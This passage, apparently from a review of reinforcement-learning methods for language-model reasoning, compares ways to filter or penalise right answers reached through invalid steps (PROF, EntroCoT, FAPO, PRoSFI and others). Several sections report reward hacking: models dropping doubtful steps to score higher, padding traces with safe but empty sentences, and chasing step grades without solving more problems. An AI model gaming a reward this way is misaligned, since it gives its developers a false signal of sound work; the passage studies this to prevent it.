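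Filtering by both answer and steps doesn't completely remove the effect of the process reward model's mistakes. When Ye and colleagues sampled more rollouts per question and still trained on four, accuracy rose at first and then fell. With 16 rollouts to choose from, the four kept are those the process reward model rates highest, so its mistakes matter more. Accuracy held up until 12 rollouts with PROF-POS, longer than with PROF-BOTH. Using a weaker process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters reduced PROF's accuracy less than one might expect. With it, the 7B model scored 51.0% under PROF-POS and 50.5% under PROF-BOTH, both still above GRPO.

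### Separating the step scores from the extra sampling

PROF also samples twice as many rollouts as the GRPO baseline and balances right and wrong answers, and either change could raise accuracy without any step check. To test this, Ye and colleagues ran a version that drops rollouts at random from both groups, which scored only slightly above GRPO. They also tried filtering by the number of steps, to check that PROF wasn't just favouring longer solutions. That version scored 47.6% on the 7B model, below GRPO.

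Filtering only the wrong answers helped less than filtering only the right ones. Ranking all eight rollouts in a single list was the worst variant. Wrong solutions often contain many valid steps, so their averages are hard to compare with those of right solutions, and the single list removed too many of them.

The other fair comparison is at equal computation. Ye and colleagues estimate computation by counting one unit for generating a rollout, one for scoring its steps and three for training on it. GRPO with four rollouts uses 4 + 12 = 16 units. PROF uses 8 + 8 + 12 = 28 units when the process reward model is as large as the model in training, as in the 7B runs. The 1.5B runs use the same 7B scorer, which is almost five times the size of the model in training, so the extra computation is even greater. PROF therefore used at least roughly 75% more computation than GRPO to achieve the gains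 in the table.

In the matched comparison, Ye and colleagues trained GRPO on all 16 of its rollouts (64 units), while PROF sampled 16 and trained on eight (56 units). They report that PROF still scored almost 2 points higher, with its largest lead on test problems that the untrained model never solved. If the benefit came from cleaning up hard training questions, I'd expect the opposite from the selection rule, since PROF can't drop right answers on those questions.

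 The model may have learned better habits on easier questions and carried them over.

RAFT++ gives a cleaner test because it trains only on right answers, with no wrong ones to balance them. It averaged 35.27% with four rollouts per question and 37.75% with eight. When Ye and colleagues sampled eight and used the step scores to keep four, it averaged 39.29%. Doubling the samples added about 2.5 points, and training on only the better-scored half added another 1.5. This suggests that RAFT++ gains from removing some of the correct answers reached through flawed steps, a question Xiong and colleagues couldn't answer.

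### How many flawed traces get through

The filter is much weaker than its name suggests. Ye and colleagues took the right answers that Claude had judged before training, of which 26.28% were flawed, and dropped the half with the lowest step scores. That removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. Dropping half at random would have removed 50%, and a perfect ranking would have removed all of them. For every 100 right answers, the figures work out as follows:

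| | Sound | Flawed | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right answers | 73.7 | 26.3 | 26% |
| Kept by PROF | 41.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
| Dropped by PROF | 32.7 | 17.3 | 35% |
| Kept by a random half | 36.9 | 13.1 | 26% |

Almost two thirds of the solutions PROF dropped were sound, and nearly one in five of those it kept were flawed. This may be good enough for filtering when more solutions can be sampled, because replacing a lost sound solution only takes more computation, but it would be a poor basis for punishing solutions.

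Averaging the step scores is one reason flawed traces survive filtering. Nine steps at 0.95 and one bad step at 0.10 average 0.865, more than a solution with ten steps at 0.85. Scoring each rollout by its worst step would be closer to the definition of a flawed positive, but that version reached 50.9% accuracy on the 7B model, against 51.7% for the average. Ye and colleagues think the minimum is too sensitive to a single mistaken score.

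After training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited correct answers to the test problems and found flaws in 8% of those from the GRPO model and 6% of those from the PROF model. Most of the fall from 26% therefore happened with ordinary GRPO. Distinguishing a two-point gap from chance with 95% confidence would take roughly 1,250 audited answers from each model. Skipped steps also count as flaws in the audit, and PROF-trained models write more steps, which may explain some of the difference.

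In a separate test on problems that both models had solved, Ye and colleagues restarted the solutions from each intermediate step, sampled eight continuations and counted how many reached the right answer. PROF's solutions scored 9.2% to 37.4% higher on all five benchmarks. This shows that its partial solutions were better starting points, but it doesn't quite show that every step was valid.

### Removing traces that mislead another model

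PROF filters solutions while the model is learning. *EntroCoT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead filters large existing collections of worked solutions before fine-tuning. The paper supports this approach partly with a problem from MetaMathQA, a widely used collection. Jerry takes two antacids of 2 grams each, containing 5% zinc, and x smaller ones of 1 gram each, containing 15% zinc, for a total of 650 milligrams of zinc. The stored solution counts only one of the large antacids and finds x = 3.67. It then rounds down to 3, the correct answer, because antacids are taken whole.

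EntroCoT doesn't try to judge whether a step is valid. It asks whether a partial solution makes the right answer easier to reach:

1. DeepSeek-R1 reads the solution, and the method records how uncertain it is about each next token. High uncertainty marks places where the argument could have gone several ways.
2. The method cuts the solution into five segments at these places. It puts more cuts in the parts with more uncertain tokens, and spreads them out so that they don't bunch together.
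3. A small model, Qwen3-4B, gets the problem and the first segment, and tries eight times to finish the solution. It does the same with the first two segments, then three, then four. The fifth is left out because it usually gives away the answer.
4. The solution stays in the training set only if the success rate never falls from one point to the next.

The filter would keep a solution with 3, 4, 4 and 7 successes out of eight and remove one with 3, 6, 2 and 7, because something in the third segment led the small model to fail more often. It puts solutions with no successes at any point in a separate group, which it also excludes from training.

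The test is noisy with only eight attempts. If a harmless solution left the small model's true success rate at 50% throughout, the four measured rates would be in non-decreasing order only about 11% of the time, so the filter would usually reject it. At a true rate of 95%, the solution would pass about 36% of the time, and at 100% it would always pass. Since EntroCoT kept 87% of MetaMathQA and 56% of NuminaMath, a harder collection, the small model probably solved a large share of these problems every time. On those problems, a flawed step that the model can ignore won't lower the success rate, so the filter keeps the flawed solution.

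A step that introduces a correct expression without justification should pass easily, because the small model can use the expression and succeed more often. So EntroCoT is better suited to catching misleading steps than the miracle steps that Mang and colleagues describe.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each collection. The table gives their average accuracy in percent over six mathematics benchmarks, with the number of training solutions in brackets. The "random cuts" version is the same except that the cuts fall at random places.

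| Model | Collection | Full set | Random cuts | EntroCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MetaMathQA | 25.94 (395k) | 24.62 (332k) | 28.25 (344k) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NuminaMath | 32.48 (859k) | 33.13 (515k) | 35.19 (480k) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MetaMathQA | 25.18 (395k) | 25.33 (332k) | 27.58 (344k) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath | 40.88 (859k) | 40.67 (515k) | 46.05 (480k) |

Models trained on EntroCoT's subset outscored those trained on the full set in all four cases, by 2.3 to 5.2 points, with less training. Part of this gain comes from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. When Llama was trained on MetaMathQA, its score there rose from 7.5% to 15%, or from three problems to six, which accounts for more than half of the average gain in that case.

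The random-cut results are harder to explain. That version removed 40% of NuminaMath using the same sampling test but gained almost nothing. Cutting at uncertain tokens without spreading the cuts out also gained almost nothing, and it lost 1.7 points on Qwen with NuminaMath. Li and colleagues argue that a badly placed cut leaves a mistake and its correction in the same segment, so the success rate never drops. That may be right, but it is odd for the cut points to matter this much when the test is so noisy. Differences between training runs might explain some of the effect.

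They also don't compare with a random 480,000 solutions from NuminaMath, which would show whether the choice of solutions matters or only their number. The filter also changes the mix of problems by removing those the small model never solves. Filtering doesn't always help. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), the OpenThoughts3 project tried many ways to filter by answer and found none clearly better than training on everything. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), models fine-tuned on incorrect traces gave the best final answers on one question-answering dataset and about equally good ones on two others, though models trained on correct traces wrote better intermediate steps.

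EntroCoT also requires a lot of computation. Making eight attempts from each of four partial solutions per example in NuminaMath comes to about 27 million attempts. Li and colleagues used 96 GPUs for these and another 64 to run DeepSeek-R1. They suggest recovering some of the rejected examples by having a stronger model rewrite each solution from the point where the success rate fell. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) uses a similar measure, the change in the chance of solving the problem from one point to the next, to filter what a small model learns from a larger one.

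An example from Li and colleagues also shows how hard it is to say what is wrong with a flawed solution. In the problem, people mark the days they can't attend a meeting, and the solver must find the day when most can. The stored solution counts the marks for each day and picks the day with the fewest. This method is correct, because the day with the fewest absences is the day with the most people present, but Li and colleagues say it reverses the question and makes the whole solution invalid. The errors are in the counting. The solution finds one mark on Monday, none on Wednesday and one on Friday, but the table has two, one and two.

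### Two conditions on fine-tuning examples

*Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the model's own solutions. The model fine-tunes only on solutions that have the right answer and the required layout, with numbered steps in one block and the answer in another. This filter doesn't check whether the steps are valid, so a solution with nonsensical steps would pass if its answer and layout were correct.

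A separate reward depends on the content of the steps. After each step, the method measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer and gives credit only when that probability exceeds its previous high, so a solution that lowers the probability gets no credit for bringing it back up to that level. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a mathematically invalid step can still earn credit if it makes the correct answer more likely.

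Wang and colleagues also trained 3B models without the fine-tuning to see what it contributed. On text problems, average accuracy was 64.9% without it and 65.1% with it, though accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was four points higher without it. On problems with images, the fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 53.0% to 59.0%. Each result comes from a single run. Wang and colleagues take this as support for requiring both a correct answer and valid steps, but they didn't test fine-tuning on examples filtered by only one of these conditions or by neither.

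Other developers have checked the steps directly. *WebWatcher* (2025), which trained a system to answer questions by searching the web and examining images, kept a trace only if its answer matched the reference and GPT-4o found every step consistent with the one before. The GPT-4o check was meant to remove right answers reached by guessing. *WebWatcher* also required at least three tool calls, to encourage reasoning in several steps instead of shortcuts. *ChainLM* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) had no reference answers because ChatGPT had written its questions, so it kept a solution only if a majority of ChatGPT, Claude and PaLM judged the reasoning correct. Neither project reports what the step check added, so these examples don't show how well such filters work.

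### Keeping steps whose code runs

If a reasoning step comes with code, running the code takes less compute than having a language model check the step. In *rStar-Math* (2025), a small model writes each step in words and again in Python, and the method discards any step whose code fails to run. It also tries many possible next steps and scores each by how often it leads to a right answer. After four rounds of this on 747,000 problems, a 7B model reached 90.0% on the MATH benchmark, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). Since the method also relies on search and a process reward model, the result doesn't show how much the code check contributed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) relied on test cases for *rStar-Coder*, a later dataset of 580,000 solutions to programming problems. Test cases check the finished program, not the reasoning that led to it.

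Code can run without errors and still be wrong. For example, the mistaken step in the antacid problem would become a line multiplying 2 by 0.05, which is valid code. Puduppully and Iyer (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often this happens, using synthetic school mathematics problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained models only on valid solutions. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of right answers still had invalid traces, and more than half of those traces passed every check on form and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. If a filter checked only form and arithmetic, at least 19% of the right answers it kept would therefore have invalid traces.

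An alternative to filtering is to build solutions from program runs. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes running a program and turning the record of its execution into a written solution. Each step then matches something the program did, so flawed solutions don't have to be filtered out, but this works only for problems that a program can solve.

### Keeping steps whose proof checks

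Proof checkers are stricter. Lean, the one most used in this work, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. When the task is to write a Lean proof, there is no separate answer to check, so a valid proof meets both conditions. The training data for *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) consists of proofs that Lean accepted, some of which are corrections paired with the original failed attempts.

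Ordinary mathematics must be translated into formal logic before its steps can be checked this way, and each translation can fail. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) started with 84,641 solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Removing problems that were too easy or unsolvable left 19,543. Claude translated these into formal logic, and 14,117 remained after checks and the removal of duplicates. The formal stage removed 28% of the solutions that reached it, and the whole process kept one in six. In a subset of 9,162 solutions, 59.55% of the formal proofs gave exactly the expected result, and the rest needed further checking.

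*Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (2026) describes a less strict check. The model learns to fill a gap of three to seven steps in a solution, and an example enters the training set only if Python or Lean can check the step just before the gap and the step just after it. The steps inside the gap come from reference solutions and don't have to pass this check.

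*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) tested rewarding a model for writing a complete Lean proof after each written solution. The model earned the reward on only 13.77% of attempts on a hard set of logic problems and 4.35% on a harder one. Its accuracy and the soundness of its reasoning both ended up below those of a model trained on answers alone. The proofs that Lean accepted were usually a single command that had Lean find the proof automatically, and they had little to do with the reasoning the model had written.

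## Withholding reward from right answers with invalid steps

A filter such as PROF keeps some flawed positives out of the update, but it doesn't train the model to avoid them. Developers can do that by changing the reward. They train on every rollout, check the steps of those with right answers, and give less reward to those that fail.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines two marks for each rollout. The trace mark is 1 if the reasoning is logically accurate and complete, and the answer mark is 1 if the answer is right. Answer-only selection uses the answer mark as the reward, and a hard gate would use the product of the two marks. Developers can't observe the true trace mark, so they use the result of a step check instead, and any mistakes in the check carry over into the reward.

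### A penalty that runs from nothing to a hard gate

In FAPO (Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization), Ding and colleagues use a parameter λ to set the penalty for flawed positives, which are right answers with invalid steps. A right answer with valid steps gets a reward of +1, a wrong answer gets −1, and a flawed positive gets 1 − λ. At λ = 0, a flawed positive gets the same reward as a right answer with valid steps, which is answer-only selection. At λ = 2, it gets the same reward as a wrong answer, which is the hard gate.

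GRPO then standardises the rewards within each group, so the effect of λ depends on what else is in the group. Suppose eight rollouts contain two sound traces, three flawed positives and three wrong answers. At λ = 1 the rewards add up to 2 + 0 − 3 = −1, so the mean is −0.125. The squared rewards average 0.625, which gives a variance of 0.609 and a standard deviation of 0.78. A flawed positive earns 0, just above the mean, and its advantage is 0.125/0.78 = +0.16. The same calculation for the other rules gives:

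| λ | Reward for a flawed positive | Advantage: sound trace | Advantage: flawed positive | Advantage: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (answer-only) | +1 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 1 | 0 | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |
| 2 (hard gate) | −1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Compared with answer-only selection, training at λ = 1 encourages the sound traces almost twice as strongly. It still encourages the flawed positives, but only about a fifth as strongly. The hard gate discourages the flawed positives. It also discourages the wrong answers less than half as strongly as answer-only selection does, because six rollouts now lie below the mean instead of three.

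### When a flawed positive starts to lose

The value of λ at which encouragement turns into discouragement follows from the group's mean. Let α be the share of sound traces and β the share of wrong answers, so that the remaining 1 − α − β are flawed positives. The mean reward is

$$\text{mean} = \alpha - \beta + (1-\lambda)(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

A flawed positive has a negative advantage when its reward, 1 − λ, is below this mean. Subtracting (1 − λ)(1 − α − β) from both sides leaves

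$$(1-\lambda)(\alpha+\beta) < \alpha - \beta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \lambda > \frac{2\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The turning point doesn't depend on the share of flawed positives. They all earn the same reward, so they are above the group's mean exactly when that reward is above the average of the other rollouts. In the example, α is 2/8 and β is 3/8, so the turning point is λ = 1.2. Flawed positives therefore still gain a little at λ = 1 and lose at λ = 2.

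Ding and colleagues write the same condition in terms of ρ = α/β, the number of sound traces for each wrong answer. The turning point is λ = 2/(ρ + 1), so their default of λ = 1 puts it at ρ = 1. Training encourages flawed positives while wrong answers outnumber sound traces, and discourages them once the reverse is true.

They describe this as a shift during training from a warm-up stage to a refinement stage. But GRPO compares rollouts for the same question, so the switch happens separately for each question. In a single update, the model can learn from flawed positives on a hard competition problem and learn to avoid them on an easy one.

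Their second argument for the penalty, that it makes training more stable by shrinking the advantages of right-answer rollouts, is mistaken. They infer the smaller advantages from a larger standard deviation of the rewards, which does exceed that of ordinary GRPO once ρ is above 4/λ − 1, or 3 at the default setting. But the penalty also lowers the mean reward, which leaves sound traces further above it. With four sound traces, three flawed positives and one wrong answer, the standard deviation rises from 0.66 to 0.70, but the advantage of a sound trace rises from +0.38 to +0.90 and that of a flawed positive goes from +0.38 to −0.54, so both get larger updates than before. The advantage of a sound trace rises for any mixture of the three kinds when λ is at most 2. Their training curves were smoother than the baseline's, but this calculation doesn't explain why.

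### Questions with no sound rollout

If a group has no sound traces, α is 0 and the turning point is λ = 2. When λ is below 2, the flawed positives are the best rollouts in the group and training encourages them. At λ = 2, every rollout earns −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

A group with only two levels of reward has another property. Standardising removes the size of the gap between them, so the advantages are the same whether the gap is large or small. The table shows two such groups:

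| Group of eight | λ = 0 | Any λ between 0 and 2 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 flawed positives, 5 wrong answers | Flawed +1.29, wrong −0.77 | Flawed +1.29, wrong −0.77 | All zero |
| 5 sound traces, 3 flawed positives | All zero | Sound +0.77, flawed −1.29 | Sound +0.77, flawed −1.29 |

On the hardest questions, then, a flawed-positive penalty has no effect until it becomes a hard gate, which removes the training signal. A penalty of λ = 1.5 keeps as much of the signal from these questions as answer-only selection does. Penalties very close to 2 are an exception, because the two rewards are nearly equal there and implementations that add a small constant to the denominator shrink the advantages. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images by searching for evidence, includes such a constant in its formula.

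If a model writes a sound trace for a question one time in twenty, a group of eight traces has a 66% chance of containing no sound ones. A hard gate wastes every group without a sound trace, including groups with right answers.

The second row of the table shows what the penalty adds on easy questions. If all eight answers are right, answer-only selection can't distinguish between them, as *HaPRL* points out. Any penalty, however small, makes such groups useful again. But it can also heavily penalize sound traces when the step check makes a mistake. If the check wrongly flags one of eight sound traces, that trace gets an advantage of −2.65, and choosing a smaller λ doesn't reduce the effect.

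The same trouble appears in training for tasks on websites. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two opposite failures. If each step earns its own reward, the model keeps filling in form fields and never submits the form. If a hard gate withholds all reward until the task succeeds, a model that fails every task early in training gets no reward. The paper recommends always rewarding structure and safety, rewarding progress only when a program can confirm it, and making other rewards, such as those for efficiency, depend on reaching the goal. The goal condition should be soft at first and become hard once the model succeeds some of the time.

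Another remedy is to ensure that each group contains a sound trace, as Liu and colleagues did with ANCHOR, though they used answer rewards rather than a gate. *VeriGate* (2026) leaves GRPO unchanged when rollouts earn different answer rewards, and uses a process reward model's scores only when every rollout earns zero. The same fallback would work for a hard gate.

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a process reward model only to find the first mistake in a wrong rollout, and gives the steps before it a fraction of the full reward. Of 3,000 wrong rollouts, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and on average 34% of the rollout came before it. The paper also tests whether these correct beginnings are useful. On 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, a model failed all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from one of the correct beginnings.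 Each beginning had 32 continuations, however, so a problem could have received up to 1,024 extra attempts, and some of the successes may come from the extra sampling.

They also give a theoretical argument using a simplified model, in which a question is a branching tree with H layers of steps and few paths lead to the right answer. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, learning a nearly optimal strategy takes at least 2^H/H samples with answer rewards and at most about H with rewards for correct opening steps. With ten layers, that is roughly 100 samples versus 10. The proof assumes that the first mistake is located correctly, but real process reward models often get this wrong.

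Paying for parts of wrong solutions relaxes the requirement of a right answer, though only on questions where the gate would otherwise teach nothing.

### What the penalty did for accuracy

FAPO's penalty is meant to let a model learn from flawed positives early in training and to discourage them later, because Ding and colleagues think that rewarding flawed traces as much as sound ones holds a model back once it can write sound ones.

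They tried a hard gate first. While training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they had Qwen3-32B look for correct answers with invalid steps, and gave those the same reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first than under answer-only rewards but ended considerably higher. So a hard gate doesn't stop a model from learning if it can already solve a reasonable share of the training questions. The slow start fits the arithmetic above, since a weak model has more groups without a sound trace.

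Qwen3-32B was too slow to use throughout training, so for the main experiments they trained a checker with four billion parameters and set λ = 1. The baseline was GRPO with several common improvements and rewards based only on the final answer. Both methods sampled eight rollouts per question. The table shows Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy, in percent, after each kind of training.

| Benchmark | Answer-only | FAPO | Gain |
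|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 38.9 | 42.4 | 3.5 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 29.5 | 33.5 | 4.0 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 85.0 | 91.6 | 6.6 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 72.8 | 74.6 | 1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.6 | 33.6 | 5.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 51.0 | 53.1 | 2.1 |
| Average | 51.0 | 54.8 | 3.8 |

FAPO did better on all six. Some gains are small in absolute terms. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so a gain of 3.5 to 4 points is about one more problem solved. The gain in programming is the most surprising, because the training questions were all mathematics. It suggests the model learned something more general than how to satisfy a mathematics checker.

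Ding and colleagues also reported accuracy throughout training instead of only at a chosen point. FAPO was more accurate than the baseline at nearly every evaluation and avoided the baseline's drop late in training, so the gain is less likely to depend on a lucky choice of checkpoint.

FAPO's traces also got shorter. In both runs the model first relied on making mistakes and correcting them, which takes many tokens. With the penalty, it gradually moved to shorter solutions that were right the first time. Ding and colleagues welcome this and suggest that a right answer that depends on a long series of corrections can count as a kind of flawed positive. DeepSeek, by contrast, treated the self-correction that appeared in R1-Zero as a success of answer-only training. FAPO's results show that a model can lose some of this behaviour and still become more accurate, at least at 32 billion parameters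 and with traces of about 2,300 tokens.

### How large the penalty should be

Ding and colleagues varied the penalty in the 7B model by choosing different turning points ρ. Two of the λ values they report for these runs don't fit their formula, λ = 2/(ρ + 1). They give λ = 1/3 for ρ = 2 and λ = −1/3 for ρ = 1/2, but the formula gives 2/3 and 4/3. These two reported numbers are actually 1 − λ, the reward for a flawed positive. The other two reported values are λ itself.

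| Turning point ρ | λ as printed | λ from the formula | Reward for a flawed positive | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (answer-only) | 0 | 0 | +1 | 32.1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | +1/3 | 34.6 |
| 1 (default) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 36.8 |
| 1/2 | −1/3 | 4/3 | −1/3 | 39.6 |

Reproducing the best setting requires λ = 4/3. Setting λ to −1/3 would turn the penalty into a bonus, and a flawed positive would earn 4/3, more than a sound trace.

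On this reading, the scores rise by 2.2 to 2.8 points with each increase in the penalty. Ding and colleagues call their method parameter-free because the majority rule fixes λ at 1, but the harsher setting scored almost three points higher than this default, and they acknowledge that the best performance requires tuning. The largest penalty in the table scored highest, so the best penalty could be larger still. Each setting has only one score, so differences between runs could account for part of the trend.

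A harsh penalty leaves the hardest questions unaffected, which helps explain why it works. Raising λ from 2/3 to 4/3 changes nothing on questions without a sound rollout, so the model keeps its early source of right answers. The change only affects groups in which the model has already written a sound trace. At λ = 4/3, training starts to discourage flawed positives when there is more than one sound trace for every two wrong answers. This suggests searching for the best λ between 1 and 2, excluding 2.

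### The cost of checking every right answer

Penalizing invalid steps requires a verdict during training on each rollout with a right answer. FAPO's checker writes an analysis before giving each verdict. In the 7B run, these analyses averaged 3,000 tokens, while the traces averaged 1,100.

Ding and colleagues report that checking still added less than 20% to training time. The checker runs on separate servers and starts on each trace as soon as the model finishes writing it. Checking took up 18% of the time in the 7B run and 14% in the 32B run. It took only 10% in a run with Qwen3-4B, whose traces averaged 12,000 tokens, because the checker's analysis grew to just 3,800 tokens. Checking therefore takes a smaller share of training time when traces are longer.

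These figures measure time, and the extra computation could be larger. PROF's overhead of at least 75% isn't comparable because it measures computation. Developers can avoid checking some steps by checking the answer first, as *HaPRL* does, since the steps of a wrong answer don't affect the reward.

### Paying in full only when a prover accepts every step

The most demanding version of this reward uses a formal prover as the step check. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* found that a 7B model could rarely write complete Lean proofs of its own steps. Its main method, PRoSFI, asks the model for much less:

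1. The model reasons in ordinary language. With each step it writes a short record, which lists the premises and earlier steps it relies on, the logical rule it applies and the conclusion in formal language.
2. Each record may rely on at most four premises or earlier steps, so that steps stay small. The last conclusion must match the statement that the question asks about.
3. A program turns each record into a small problem, which is whether these premises imply this conclusion.
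4. An automatic prover tries to solve each of these small problems.

The model writes only the statements that need proving, not the proofs. If the answer is right and the prover accepts every step, the reward is 1. A right answer with a step that fails earns 0.3, a wrong answer in the correct format earns 0.1, and anything else earns 0.

PRoSFI's rewards can be converted to FAPO's scale because adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change GRPO's advantages. Rescaling the range from 0.1 to 1 so that it runs from −1 to +1 turns the 0.3 into −0.56, which corresponds to λ = 1.56. PRoSFI is therefore a little harsher than FAPO's best setting, but it isn't a hard gate. When no rollout passes the prover, right answers still earn more reward than wrong ones, so the model can keep learning.

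The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 problems from ProverQA, a collection of artificial logic puzzles. The puzzles give their premises in formal language, so the model doesn't have to translate them. The researchers removed problems whose answer was "Uncertain", which left only true and false as answers, so the model could be right half of the time by guessing. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger language model, judged whether the reasoning was sound. In the table, "Extra" is a harder set of 128 new problems, and all numbers are percentages of all responses.

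| Test set | Reward | Right answer | Right answer and sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Answer only | 91.31 | 21.97 |
| Hard | Complete Lean proofs | 92.29 | 33.11 |
| Hard | PRoSFI | 92.97 | 76.07 |
| Extra | Answer only | 86.96 | 11.87 |
| Extra | Complete Lean proofs | 83.15 | 10.45 |
| Extra | PRoSFI | 91.94 | 56.10 |

Before training, the model got 46.0% of the Hard problems right and gave sound reasoning for 9.0%. Training with answer-only rewards doubled its accuracy, but only about a quarter of its right answers had sound reasoning. PRoSFI raised that share to about four fifths without losing accuracy, and it gained five points on the Extra set.

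In the paper's results, requiring complete Lean proofs lowered both accuracy and soundness on the Extra set but raised both on the Hard set, compared with answer-only rewards. The paper's text says only that both fell. The small change in accuracy is expected from the reward values. The model earned the full reward on few of its attempts, so in many groups the only difference in reward was between 0.3 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one, which amounts to answer-only selection.

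PRoSFI's gain in soundness could come from its prover-based reward, its output format, or both. The PRoSFI model had to name the premises and the rule for every step, while the model trained on answers alone wrote ordinary prose. Spelling out steps this way might make reasoning sounder even if the reward didn't depend on the prover. Separating the two effects would require training a model to write steps in the same format and rewarding it only for its answers.

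The researchers repeated the comparison on Knights and Knaves, puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth and the solver must work out which. They trained on puzzles with three to seven people and tested on two to eight. Accuracy on three-person puzzles was 99.81% with answer-only rewards and 99.31% with PRoSFI, and on eight-person puzzles it was 94.25% and 97.38%. PRoSFI raised the share of responses with both a right answer and sound reasoning by 21 to 35 percentage points at every size. Eight people allow 256 combinations, so guessing explains little of the accuracy on those puzzles. PRoSFI's higher accuracy there is modest evidence that checking steps helps a model handle problems harder than those it trained on.

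The prover is also useful after training. The researchers sampled several solutions to each problem and returned one that the prover accepted, or took a majority vote if it accepted none. The share of sound solutions kept rising with more samples. The model trained on answers alone didn't improve in this way, because a majority vote selects the most popular answer but doesn't identify which of the solutions behind it are valid.

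### Checks on evidence and consistency

Outside mathematics and logic, the steps often have to agree with a source. *FaithRL* (2026) rewards traces whose steps rest on the required evidence and discourages unsupported steps, even when they lead to the right answer. It also trains the model to decline to answer when there isn't enough evidence. *HaPRL* multiplies the reward for the answer by a score for how well the model gathered its evidence, so a lucky guess earns less than a right answer supported by the model's searches. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right answer also earns nothing if the evidence score is 0.

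*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) replaces the step check with a consistency test. The method, ACRE, applies to multiple-choice questions about images and videos. Ordinary GRPO made the model more accurate on these questions, but its reasoning traces agreed with its final answers less often. After the model answers, ACRE shuffles the answer options and has the model answer again from the same trace. If the trace points to an answer, the model should pick that answer wherever it appears in the list. The reward depends on whether the answer is right and whether the two answers agree.

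On average, ACRE scored 2.2 points higher than GRPO on video questions and 1.5 points higher on mathematics questions with images. It also restored the agreement between traces and answers to at least its earlier level. ACRE helps when a model reasons about one option and then names another, but it doesn't catch a bad argument that leads clearly to the right option, because the model will choose that option again after the options are shuffled. In the question about magnets, for example, a trace that misreads the poles but describes the correct outcome would pass.

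### Rewarding the share of correct steps

FAPO's penalty depends only on whether a right-answer trace contains an invalid step, which seems wasteful because it ignores how much of the trace was correct. Ding and colleagues tried a reward that scored each trace by the proportion of steps before the first mistake.

The model learned to leave out the steps it was unsure of. A ten-step solution with an error in the eighth step scores 7/10, but if the model writes only the four steps it is most confident about and then gives its answer, it scores 4/4. Accuracy rose faster than the baseline's at first and then stopped improving. The reward was meant to make the reasoning more reliable, but the traces jumped from one safe statement to another, which made the reasoning harder to check.

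*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports the opposite problem in small models trained to answer questions from a given text. A separate model judged each sentence of a trace, giving +1 if it agreed with the text and −1 otherwise. The trained models learned to write sentences that were correct but added nothing. The paper therefore penalises a correct sentence that is too similar to others in the trace, but only when the model keeps returning to the same point.

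The difference comes from how the rewards are combined. A model rewarded for each valid sentence can get a higher reward by adding safe sentences, while one rewarded for the proportion of valid sentences can do so by dropping doubtful ones. Adding safe sentences can also raise an average, as Ye and colleagues saw with Blend.

When a single verdict covers the whole trace, a model gains nothing by padding it but can still gain by skipping steps. Leaving out a doubtful step can make a flawed positive look sound and earn the full reward. Ding and colleagues attribute FAPO's shorter traces to less self-correction, but skipped steps could also explain some of the shortening. Their checker is instructed to go through a solution paragraph by paragraph and report the first one that contains an error, so it may miss a gap between two correct paragraphs.

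## Grading the steps once the answer is right

Suppose one solution derives its answer correctly but makes a mistake while double-checking it, and another reaches the right answer by invalidly cancelling digits. A hard gate or a flawed-positive penalty gives both solutions the same reward, because both methods use a single pass-or-fail verdict on the steps. A graded step score could lower the reward slightly for the first solution and much more for the second.

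Mang and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters to grade solutions from 0 to 10. Of the solutions graded 0, 98.2% were flawed positives, compared with 17.6% of those graded 10. But when they used the grades to pick out flawed positives, the best cut-off was full marks, which turns the grade back into a pass or fail. The better argument for grading is that, during training, the model has to learn which of several imperfect solutions to imitate.

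Grading the steps matters most on hard questions, where often no rollout has both a correct answer and valid steps. The model then learns nothing from a reward that requires both, and a milder penalty gives every correct answer with flawed steps the same reward. Grades can still rank these answers. The risk is that a model learns to get good grades without solving more problems, as happened when Ye and colleagues added average step scores to the answer reward. One remedy is to count the grade only when the answer is right.

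### Using the right answer as the gate

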